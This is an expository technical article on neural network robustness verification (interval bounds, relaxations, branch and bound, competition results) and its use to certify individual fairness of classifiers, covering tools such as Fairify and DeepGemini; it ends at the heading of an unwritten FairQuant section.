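# Applying neural network robustness verification to fairness and to natural language processing models

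## What a robustness verifier proves and how it computes bounds

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this for a network with numerical inputs, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. The field grew largely out of a weakness in image classifiers, whose labels can change when pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice. An attack is a program that searches for such changes, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether any exist. Researchers have since adapted verifiers to check whether a classifier treats similar people alike and whether a text model keeps its answer when someone replaces words with similar ones. Both adaptations use the same few techniques for bounding what a network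 can output.

### Local robustness as a worst-case problem

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is locally robust around an input x₀, whose correct class is y, if it picks y for every input in the perturbation set S(x₀). This set contains all the altered versions of x₀ that should not change the predicted class. For images, it is usually a box, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Whoever writes the specification chooses the set, and the proof covers only the inputs in it. A global property, unlike local robustness, must hold across the whole input domain.

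Verification then becomes an optimisation problem, which Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, set out for text classifiers. For each wrong class k:

maximise scoreₖ(x) − score_y(x) over all x in S(x₀)

If the maximum is negative for every k, no allowed change can alter the decision. If it is positive for some k, the input that reaches it is a counterexample. Some binary classifiers compute a single score f(x) and pick the positive class when f(x) ≥ 0. For an input in the positive class, the task is to find the minimum of f over the set.

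Finding the exact optimum takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers approximate it from both sides. They bound the worst case over the whole set at once, and they run an attack to look for a concrete failure. The bound may be tight enough to prove the property, the attack may find a counterexample, or time may run out with the property undecided. The annual verification competition scores entrants on these outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a property, a network and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

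The heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier will leave some true properties undecided. Unsound tools are still useful for finding counterexamples, since anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. SobolBox, a competition entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and local search. The true range may be wider than the estimate, so its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

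### Interval bounds

The cheapest sound method is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Each layer of a standard network has two steps. The affine step computes a weighted sum z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sum is smallest when every term is smallest, and a term with a positive weight is smallest at lᵢ, while a term with a negative weight is smallest at uᵢ. This gives

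lower bound of z = b + Σ (over wᵢ > 0) wᵢlᵢ + Σ (over wᵢ < 0) wᵢuᵢ

upper bound of z = b + Σ (over wᵢ > 0) wᵢuᵢ + Σ (over wᵢ < 0) wᵢlᵢ

The second step applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This function never decreases as z increases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same reasoning covers any increasing activation function. Operations that combine several varying quantities, such as products and softmax, need separate rules. Huang and colleagues point out that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which makes it practical to repeat throughout training.

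Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, whose own subject is the repair of unfair networks, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ in [0, 8] and x₂ in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + 6x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − 6x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The lower bound of z₁ is 0 − 6 = −6 and its upper bound is 8 + 6 = 14. For z₂, the weight on x₂ is negative, so the bounds use the opposite ends of the range of x₂ and are also −6 and 14. After the ReLU, both hidden neurons lie in [0, 14]. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1.

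No input produces −1.8, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 14 at the same input. But h₁ reaches 14 only at x₁ = 8, x₂ = 1, where h₂ is 2, and h₂ reaches 14 only at x₂ = −1. When both sums are non-negative, x₂ cancels and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 16. When either sum is negative, h₁ + h₂ stays below 12. The lowest possible output is therefore 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which the network produces at (8, 1), and the exact range is [−0.6, 1].

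The interval bounds for z₁ and z₂ are each exact, but combining them introduces error because the method lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently, although both depend on x₂. In a deeper network this can happen at every layer, and the bounds may become too wide to prove anything.

### Linear relaxation

A remedy is to carry linear expressions through the network instead of bare numbers, so that shared terms can cancel. Affine steps are already linear. A ReLU is linear too if its input cannot change sign: when l ≥ 0 it passes z on unchanged, and when u ≤ 0 it returns zero. Verification researchers call such a neuron stable. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a kink at zero inside the interval. The triangular relaxation replaces the kinked graph with the smallest triangle around it:

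h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third condition is that the neuron's output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Every true value of the neuron lies in the triangle, so bounds that hold throughout the triangle are sound.

In the example l = −6 and u = 14, so h₁ ≤ 0.7(z₁ + 6) and h₂ ≤ 0.7(z₂ + 6). Putting both into the formula for the output gives

y ≥ 1 − 0.07(z₁ + z₂ + 12) = 1 − 0.07(2x₁ + 12) = 0.16 − 0.14x₁

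The bound no longer depends on x₂. It is lowest at x₁ = 8, where it equals −0.96. Intervals give −1.8, and the true minimum is −0.6. The remaining gap comes from the triangle relaxation. For example, at the input (8, 0), both sums and both hidden neurons equal 8, but the relaxation allows each neuron to be as high as 9.8.

### Exact methods and unstable neurons

A verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. The ReLU is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ −0.7. The triangular relaxation alone can't prove it, because its lower bound on y is −0.96. Splitting on z₁ proves the property for the half where z₁ is negative, because y stays above −0.3 there. The other half still has a bound of −0.96, but a second split, on z₂, raises it to −0.6, which is enough to prove the property.

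| Method | Bounds on y | Is y ≥ −1? | Is y ≥ −0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1.8, 1] | undecided | undecided |
| Triangular relaxation | [−0.96, 1] | proved | undecided |
| Relaxation with two splits | [−0.6, 1] | proved | proved |

None of these methods can prove y ≥ 0, because it is false, and the input (8, 1) is a counterexample.

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Exact methods differ mainly in how they try to avoid checking every case.

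Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that there are none. The user supplies the network and the negation of the property, so any solution is a counterexample, and the property is proved if no solution exists. Reluplex lets its trial values break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only after five repairs fail to settle it. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, built as a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, all the others often became stable. Even so, one property took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total on the 41 networks where the proof succeeded, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. General-purpose solvers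 did worse on eight simple test properties with a four-hour limit. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. The optimisation package Gurobi solved three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases.

Gurobi works by mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), a study of networks for power systems, describes how this applies to a ReLU. Each unstable neuron receives a binary variable r, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, and in the usual form the constraints are

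h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·r, and h ≤ z − l(1 − r)

These constraints force h = z when r = 1 and h = 0 when r = 0. Letting r take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear programme, which is much easier to solve, and eliminating r from the constraints gives back the triangle. The quality of that relaxation depends on l and u. As *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes, tighter bounds shrink the search, which shortens the solving time. Exact solvers therefore also begin by computing bounds.

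Most of these tools use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the whole problem with a relaxation that is fast to compute. If that does not decide it, the verifier splits one neuron (or cuts the input box in two) and bounds each part again, dropping a part as soon as the bound proves the property there. The running time depends much more on how many neurons remain unstable, and how much each one loosens the bounds, than on the size of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that the number of ReLUs that cannot be proved stable rises with the perturbation size ε in every network it examines, and in some of them rises sharply past a certain ε. Training for robustness leaves more neurons stable.

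A competition benchmark named Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built it by rewriting existing networks to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, so the correct answer for each property stays the same but is harder to reach. On a set of 120 original and rewritten instances, the two strongest verifiers of 2026 decided all 120, while a basic tool that computes linear bounds without splitting decided 52.

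### Certified accuracy and attack accuracy

Each robustness proof covers one input, so researchers summarise the results over a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can rarely measure it directly because there are too many variants to check. Huang and colleagues give the example of a short sentence from a film review, in which up to three characters may be replaced by neighbouring ones on the keyboard. The sentence has 2,951 variants, and the number grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of typos allowed.

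Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy, both of which can be measured. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a verifier proves the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Attack accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for a harmful perturbation. No attack can succeed on a robust input, so attack accuracy cannot fall below robust accuracy. A wide gap between the two measurements may come from loose bounds, a weak attack, or both.

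Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be certifiable that show why both the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy matter. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with ε = 2/255. It certified 66.04% of the images for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If the timeouts are the only undecided images, the first network's robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the second's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The first network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wider network may still be more robust.

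### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, whose development team is led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the strongest general-purpose verifier by competition results. It computes linear relaxations on graphics processors, tunes them by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, and builds the conditions from each split into the bounds for that branch. It won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT from George Mason University, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. It won again in 2026, when it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

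Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds each, though on much faster hardware than Reluplex had. Branching accounts for part of the gain. SuperSimple, an entrant designed to stop after an attack and one round of linear bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

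Marabou comes from the SMT line of work. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says the tool began as a re-implementation of Reluplex and lists a wide range of research that uses it. Marabou does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rankings, so they don't show how it currently compares with α,β-CROWN.

A network's size does not reliably predict whether these tools can verify it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It decided 123 of 200 instances on two small vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy instances, but transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 instances. That result is hard to assess because the designers had also removed most instances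 with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

The competition includes a text benchmark named safeNLP. Its networks take a sentence already converted into 30 numbers and have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

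## Stating fairness as a property a verifier can check

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the definition of individual fairness that most later work adapts: a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task at hand. Their classifier M may involve chance. It assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, for example a 70% chance of seeing an offer for a particular credit card. Given a metric d, which measures how different two people are, the classifier is fair if

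D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

Here D measures the distance between two distributions. The condition is Lipschitz, meaning that outputs may differ at most in proportion to the difference between inputs. With two outcomes and the most common choice of D, if d(x, y) = 0.1, the two people's chances of seeing the offer may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The ethical judgement lies in the choice of similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they counted justifying access to such a metric among the hardest parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) finds the definition appealing but asks what it means to be similar. Verification work often starts from simpler rules that state how much two similar people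 may differ on each attribute.

### Formal definitions

The simplest rule counts two people as similar when they differ only in protected attributes, such as sex, race or age. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, call a model individually fair if no two inputs in its domain meet all of these conditions:

- every ordinary (non-protected) attribute has the same value in both
- at least one protected attribute differs
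- the model gives them different labels

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, found such a pair for a linear model that predicts income from census data. The model predicted an income of at least $50,000 for a married white man of 60 with a bachelor's degree, working eight hours a week in a professional job. Changing his race from "White" to "Other" reversed the prediction.

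Biswas and Rajan also define two variants. In ε-fairness, each ordinary attribute i may differ by up to a tolerance εᵢ, such as five years for age. This requirement is stronger because it covers every pair in the first definition and many more. Targeted fairness applies the requirement only to part of the domain, such as loan applicants who finished high school, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales.

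John and colleagues use a version that bounds the change in the model's score, now usually called ε-δ fairness:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every attribute i

Setting the tolerance to infinity for the protected attributes and zero for the rest, with δ = 0 on the labels, gives the first definition. Dwork and colleagues require that the score never change by more than K times the distance between two people. A score that meets this requirement also satisfies the ε-δ condition with δ = Kε, as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes. The reverse does not hold, because ε-δ fairness allows the score to jump by δ between two people who are almost identical.

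The specification must also state whether "score" refers to the classifier's raw score or its probability. Many binary classifiers turn a raw score z into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising z from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

The two-input network that served above to compare bounding methods can illustrate these definitions. Let x₁ be an ordinary attribute between 0 and 8, and let x₂ be a protected attribute with the values −1 and 1. The network computes

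y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

and picks the positive class when y ≥ 0. Changing the sign of x₂ swaps the two hidden neurons and leaves y unchanged. For either value of x₂, y crosses zero at x₁ = 4 and never changes by more than 0.2 per unit of x₁.

| Property | How the two people may differ | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First definition | in x₂ only | same label | holds |
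| ε-fairness | in x₂, and by up to 0.5 in x₁ | same label | fails, e.g. (4, 1) and (4.1, −1) |
| ε-fairness, target x₁ ≤ 3 | in x₂, and by up to 0.5 in x₁ | same label | holds |
| ε-δ fairness | in x₂, and by up to 0.5 in x₁ | scores within 0.1 | holds |

### Two runs of one network

A local robustness property concerns one fixed input and its altered versions. For the fairness definitions above, a verifier must consider every possible pair of people. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) classifies such a requirement as a hyperproperty, one that relates several runs of a program. No single run can violate it, so a counterexample always consists of two inputs. The paper's verifier joins two copies of the network into one larger network, then searches for two inputs that meet the similarity conditions but receive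 different labels.

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) distinguishes this global property from a local one, which requires only that one given person's label stay the same for every value of the protected attribute. If that attribute has a few possible values and the other attributes are held fixed, checking the local property takes one run of the network per value and no verifier. If the other attributes may vary within a tolerance, the check becomes an ordinary robustness problem around that person, but neither check guarantees the property for other applicants.

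Fairness also differs from certified accuracy because it does not depend on the correct label. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output, and Zhang and Sun use it as their simplest example of a provably fair model. A fairness certificate is therefore of little use without the model's accuracy.

### Why a tolerance fails at the decision boundary

The failure of ε-fairness in the example is not a fault of that network. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to two people who differ only in income, a continuous ordinary attribute. If we move from one person to the other in steps no larger than the tolerance ε, the label must change at some step, say between p and q. These two inputs are within ε of each other but have different labels, which already rules out global robustness.

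Let p′ be p with its protected attribute changed. If p and p′ have different labels, they are a counterexample to ε-fairness, because they differ only in the protected attribute. If they have the same label, then p′ and q are a counterexample, because they have different labels and differ in the protected attribute and by at most ε in income.

The argument holds for any ε above zero, however the classifier computes its label, so better training or a better verifier would not help. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the plain global robustness property unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, consider the existing definitions of robustness problematic and give a small example. They fitted a classifier with one input to five training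 points, and it labels all five correctly. Its boundary lies at about 0.695, so it labels 0.69 and 0.70 differently.

The argument does not apply to a discrete attribute when the gap between its values is wider than the tolerance, because each step has to land on a value that the attribute can take. If an attribute takes only whole numbers and the tolerance is below 1, for example, two similar people must have exactly the same value. Categories such as occupation work the same way when, as in Athavale and colleagues' definition, the distance between any two categories is 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. The argument does apply to Biswas and Rajan's example of a five-year tolerance on age, because one-year steps are within the tolerance. With age as an ordinary attribute, that property fails for every model in which age alone can change the decision.

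Bounding the score avoids the problem because a score, unlike a label, can change gradually. But someone usually has to turn the score into a decision, and people just above and just below the cut-off will still be treated differently. Dwork and colleagues' version avoids this only because their classifier draws the outcome at random, so a lender using it would have to approve some loans by lottery.

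### Confidence-based fairness

Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024 to keep the condition on labels but drop the pairs about which the network is unsure. A classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which turns its scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and its confidence is the highest of these. For a threshold κ, the property is:

if x and x′ differ in the protected attribute and are within the tolerances on all others, and confidence(x) > κ, then x and x′ have the same label

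With two classes and a continuous score, confidence drops to one half at the boundary, so a confidence threshold κ can exclude the pairs that break ε-fairness. In the example network, the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). Within 0.5 of the boundary, confidence is at most 0.513, so the property with ε = 0.5 holds at κ = 0.52. It also holds at κ = 0.65, but vacuously, because this network's confidence never reaches 0.65 and there is nobody left to compare. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be vacuously safe, but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway.

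Their tests on networks of up to 50 neurons show how much the threshold matters. For a two-class network trained on German credit-risk data, they proved fairness with respect to gender and to age at a threshold of κ = 0.5, in under 12 seconds each. The confidence of a two-class network is never below 0.5, so this threshold excluded almost nothing. For a three-class network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, they found counterexamples for gender at all confidence values. For ethnicity, they proved fairness only above a confidence of 0.999, which may cover very few defendants, and the proof took nearly three hours. They also found a counterexample for ethnicity at a confidence of 0.969. The range between the two values stayed undecided because their verifier approximates softmax when there are more than two classes.

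In 2026 Athavale and colleagues introduced a weaker condition for robustness, which applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. They argue that a system can refer uncertain cases to a person, so a disagreement involving a low-confidence prediction does little harm. This argument applies to fairness only if the system actually refers those cases. Suppose a lender's model approves a man with 95% confidence and rejects an otherwise identical woman with 60% confidence. The original condition flags this pair, but the weaker one, with a threshold of 80%, does not, even if no one reviews her rejection.

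*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) extends confidence-based fairness to models that combine the outputs of many decision trees, which are popular for tabular data about people. The score of such a model jumps at each split, so its confidence can go directly from 90% for one class to 90% for the other, in which case a threshold of 0.8 filters out nothing. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of inputs above the threshold for which no allowed change alters the label. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this distinguishes a model with a few bad pairs at the boundary from one that is unfair almost everywhere. However, the measure counts all possible inputs above the threshold, and real applicants may be concentrated in a small part of that space.

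Other researchers would check only real applicants. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) objects that the Lipschitz condition covers the whole input domain, when what matters in practice is whether actual applicants are treated unfairly. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built monitors that store a deployed system's past decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to different outputs. Under this approach, the boundary matters only if people close to it apply. Because the monitors don't use the model's internals, they can handle networks with more than 350 million parameters. But they find an unfair pair only after the system has decided both cases, and they prove nothing about future applicants.

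### Proxies for the protected attribute

A classifier that never receives the protected attribute automatically satisfies the first definition, since changing that attribute cannot change its label. Conversely, if the label is the same for every value of the protected attribute, it depends on the ordinary attributes alone. Proving the first definition over the whole domain therefore shows only that the classifier behaves like one that never receives the protected attribute.

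This still allows discrimination through proxies. Suppose two postcodes have equal populations, 90% of the people in the first belong to one ethnic group, and 90% of those in the second belong to another. A lender that approves everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second will approve 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Its classifier does not use ethnicity, so a verifier will certify it.

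Dwork and colleagues call this a redundant encoding of the protected attribute. Their best-known example is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. They also cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting the relevant field from his profile would not hide it. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the first definition "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as too permissive for the same reason.

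Experiments by John and colleagues suggest that a model may lose little accuracy when trained to pass a fairness check. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets, and all four had counterexamples. They then trained new ones with the protected attributes set to zero throughout the training data, and proved all four free of bias. Test accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points on one dataset, stayed the same on two and rose by two points on the last. The other attributes may have supplied the missing information, or the protected attributes may never have mattered much for prediction. The same training did not always remove bias from nonlinear models. Of eight, two still had counterexamples, which is possible because the protected attributes remained inputs, and verification was inconclusive for two more.

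The usual response is to broaden the definition of similar people. If the specification lets postcode vary as freely as ethnicity, people who differ in both count as similar, and the lender above fails the fairness check. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues describe subtler metrics, which weight each unprotected attribute by its correlation with the protected one or account for correlations among several attributes.

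Letting postcode vary freely gives this protection, but a model that passes the check cannot use postcode at all, even if a home insurer needs it to estimate flood risk. If the metric gives postcode a weight instead, someone has to justify that weight. Dwork and colleagues expected that comparing people from different groups might take human insight and knowledge of the field, and they noted that consulting experts is expensive. A metric that tolerates small differences in continuous attributes also brings back the boundary problem, which Benussi and colleagues avoid by bounding how much the score can change.

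Counterfactual fairness handles proxies with a causal model instead. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) describes such a model as a set of background variables, observable variables and functions associated with the observable ones. To construct a person's counterfactual, an analyst changes the protected attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it, which may include postcode and income. The classifier should then treat the person and the counterfactual alike. John and colleagues describe the first definition as a simplified form of this idea. That definition in effect assumes that the protected attribute influences none of the others.

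The causal model is hard to get right. Several causal models can fit the same data equally well, and analysts may disagree about how much ethnicity affects where someone lives. If the causal model leaves out that effect, the counterfactual keeps the original postcode, and the check misses that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

### What the specification has to record

Two certificates of "individual fairness" can prove very different things, so each needs a written record of the choices behind it.

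| Choice | Example | What makes the property stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | sex and race | adding attributes |
| Range of each attribute | 1 to 100 working hours a week | wider ranges |
| Tolerances on ordinary attributes | income within $500 | larger tolerances |
| Condition on the output | same label if confidence exceeds 0.8 | a lower threshold |
| Combinations that can occur | work experience less than age | fewer exclusions |

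A proof of a stronger property also covers the weaker ones. A counterexample to the stronger property may not violate a weaker one.

With several protected attributes, the record should specify whether two people being compared must differ in all of them or in at least one. Zhao and colleagues require at least one to differ, while the formula in Athavale and colleagues' 2024 paper requires all. Suppose sex and race each take the values 0 and 1, and a classifier approves exactly those people whose two values are equal. Changing both values at once never alters a decision, so the classifier passes if all must differ. Changing either one alone reverses every decision, so it fails if at least one must differ. How a dataset stores its attributes also matters. In the German credit data that John and colleagues used, sex and marital status form a single attribute, so two people who differ in it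 may differ in sex, marital status or both.

Biswas and Rajan took the range of each attribute from the training data, so their proofs do not cover later applicants outside those ranges. Verifiers may also widen a range to make the problem easier to solve, as John and colleagues did by letting some whole-number attributes take fractional values. Any proof over the wider range remains valid, but a counterexample may describe someone who cannot exist. In the example network, letting x₂ take every value between −1 and 1 produces the pair (4.5, 0) and (4.5, 1), which receive different labels although nobody has x₂ = 0.

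Ranges alone also allow impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three ways to treat the inputs: allow every point, allow only points that satisfy stated constraints, or assume the inputs follow a probability distribution. A proof over every point covers all real applicants, but the search for one can produce counterexamples that match no possible person. Constraints remove those counterexamples, but a badly chosen constraint can also exclude unusual but real applicants, whom the certificate then doesn't cover. A distribution, which analysts typically infer from the training data, supports only a probabilistic guarantee, and groups that are rare in that data have little effect on the guarantee.

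## Checking a trained classifier for every possible individual

The simplest fairness property requires a network to give the same label to any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. To prove it before deployment, a verifier has to cover every possible input. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) counts more than 435 trillion possible inputs for the German credit data, which have 20 attributes. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take almost 14 years. If any attribute is continuous, the number of possible inputs is infinite.

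A robustness verifier cannot directly check fairness for every possible individual. It tries to prove that all inputs in a given set receive the same label. If that set is the whole input domain, the proof can succeed only if the network makes the same decision about everyone. The fairness property allows different decisions about different people, so verifying it requires comparing each person with their own counterpart.

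### Joining two copies of the network

The usual solution is to build a larger network from two identical copies. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepGemini*, describe the construction for a small network that decides on credit from age and race. Both copies receive the same age, but each has its own input for race. The joined network therefore has three inputs (age, race and race′) and computes both decisions at once. In general, if x stands for the ordinary attributes and p and p′ for two values of the protected attribute, the verifier searches for values that satisfy

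y = f(x, p), y′ = f(x, p′), p ≠ p′, y > 0 and y′ < 0

Here f computes the network's score, and a positive score means a positive decision. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, changing the protected attribute never switches the score between positive and negative. The opposite case, y < 0 and y′ > 0, needs no separate search when p and p′ range over the same values, because swapping them turns one case into the other.

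Existing verifiers can take the joined network as input because it is an ordinary network with an ordinary property on its outputs. Biswas and Rajan had tried to check fairness with several robustness verifiers through a common interface, but the interface accepted only queries with a single network input. The joined network removes this obstacle by putting both people into one input. However, it has 2n ReLUs instead of n, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

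Kim and colleagues gave a joined network of this kind to α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples within seconds. A counterexample proves that the network can treat someone unfairly, but it does not show what share of people the network treats unfairly. Most networks that researchers have tested have counterexamples, so much of the later work measures how widespread the unfairness is.

Xie and colleagues measure fairness with a fairness score, the share of possible inputs for which changing the protected attribute cannot change the label. DeepGemini first uses the verifier Marabou to check the joined network over the whole domain. If Marabou finds a counterexample or cannot decide, DeepGemini splits the domain in two and checks each part, repeating the process as needed. At any point, the share of the domain proved fair so far is a lower bound on the score. Xie and colleagues tried several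 rules for choosing which attribute to split, including rules based on the neurons with the most influence on the decision. No rule was best in every case, and they recommend starting with random splits.

Libra, a tool from 2020, also certifies regions of the input domain, but it uses over-approximations and cannot produce a concrete counterexample. On networks of 50 to 250 hidden neurons trained on the COMPAS data, in 30 minutes DeepGemini certified an average of 51.48% of the domain and Libra certified 26.79%. Libra spent most of its time on a preliminary analysis of which neurons can be active together.

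### Fairify: partition, prune, solve

Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's tool, also encodes two copies of the network and passes the query to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. Given the full networks and a limit of 30 hours, Z3 alone settled only one of the 25 networks in their collection, so Fairify first shrinks the queries in three steps.

Fairify first divides the input domain into regions. The user sets a maximum size, and Fairify splits every attribute with a wider range into pieces no larger than that. Each combination of pieces is one region. With the paper's settings, this gave 510 regions for a bank marketing dataset, 201 for the German credit data and 16,000 for the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A counterexample in any region disproves fairness for the whole domain, but proving fairness requires a proof in every region. Fairify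 must leave the protected attribute whole, because splitting it would put the two people being compared into different regions.

The next step removes neurons. In a small region, each neuron's input has a narrow range, and many neurons are inactive throughout. Fairify uses interval bounds to find these neurons and deletes them. Where the bounds prove that a neuron is always active, Fairify replaces its ReLU with a linear function. Z3 then checks the remaining neurons one at a time, using only the ranges of the previous layer. Across the 25 networks, this pruning removed between 11% and 96% of the neurons on average. The pruning is sound because the smaller network computes the same outputs as the original within the region, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original there.

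Z3 has 100 seconds for each region. If it runs out of time, Fairify's third step is heuristic pruning. Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and lists the neurons that were never active. It then compares their magnitudes with those of the other neurons in the same layer, removes the ones below the fifth percentile, and gives Z3 another 100 seconds.

### Why heuristic pruning certifies only the pruned network

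A neuron that stays inactive on 1,000 inputs may still be active on others. If it is active for one in 100,000 possible inputs, there is about a 99% chance that 1,000 random inputs would never activate it, yet in a domain the size of the German one it would be active for more than four billion inputs. For those inputs, the pruned network may compute a different score, and possibly a different label. If Z3 then proves the pruned network fair, that does not prove the original fair. Anyone can check a counterexample, however, by running the original network on the two inputs and comparing the labels.

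Biswas and Rajan propose deploying the pruned network instead of the original. They measured no loss of accuracy from the heuristic step, but Fairify prunes each region separately, so the deployed system would have to hold many small networks and send each applicant to the right one. An organisation that keeps the original network in service should not count regions that only the heuristic step settled. This correction is small in these experiments, where Fairify resorted to the heuristic in about 14% of cases and got an answer in about a fifth of those.

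With all three steps, Fairify gave an answer for 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes, and for three more when Biswas and Rajan doubled the time limits and used smaller regions. All 22 answers were counterexamples. Fairify proved many regions fair, but it did not prove any network fair over its whole domain.

The formula in the paper is also slightly stricter than the definition it implements. It requires two people to differ in every protected attribute, while the definition requires them to differ in at least one. The main experiments use one protected attribute at a time, so this does not affect their results. Anyone who adapts the formula to several attributes should correct it.

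### FairQuant: two passes and three verdicts

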